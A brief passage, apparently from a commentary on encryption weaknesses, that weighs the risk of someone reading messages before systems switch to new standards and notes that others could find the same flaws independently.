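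The main danger of misuse is that somebody who knows the methods could read other people's messages before they switch to the new standards. A government with advance notice might be tempted to do so, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The opportunity should shrink as more systems switch. The secret may not last long anyway, since two companies found such weaknesses separately and a third could too.
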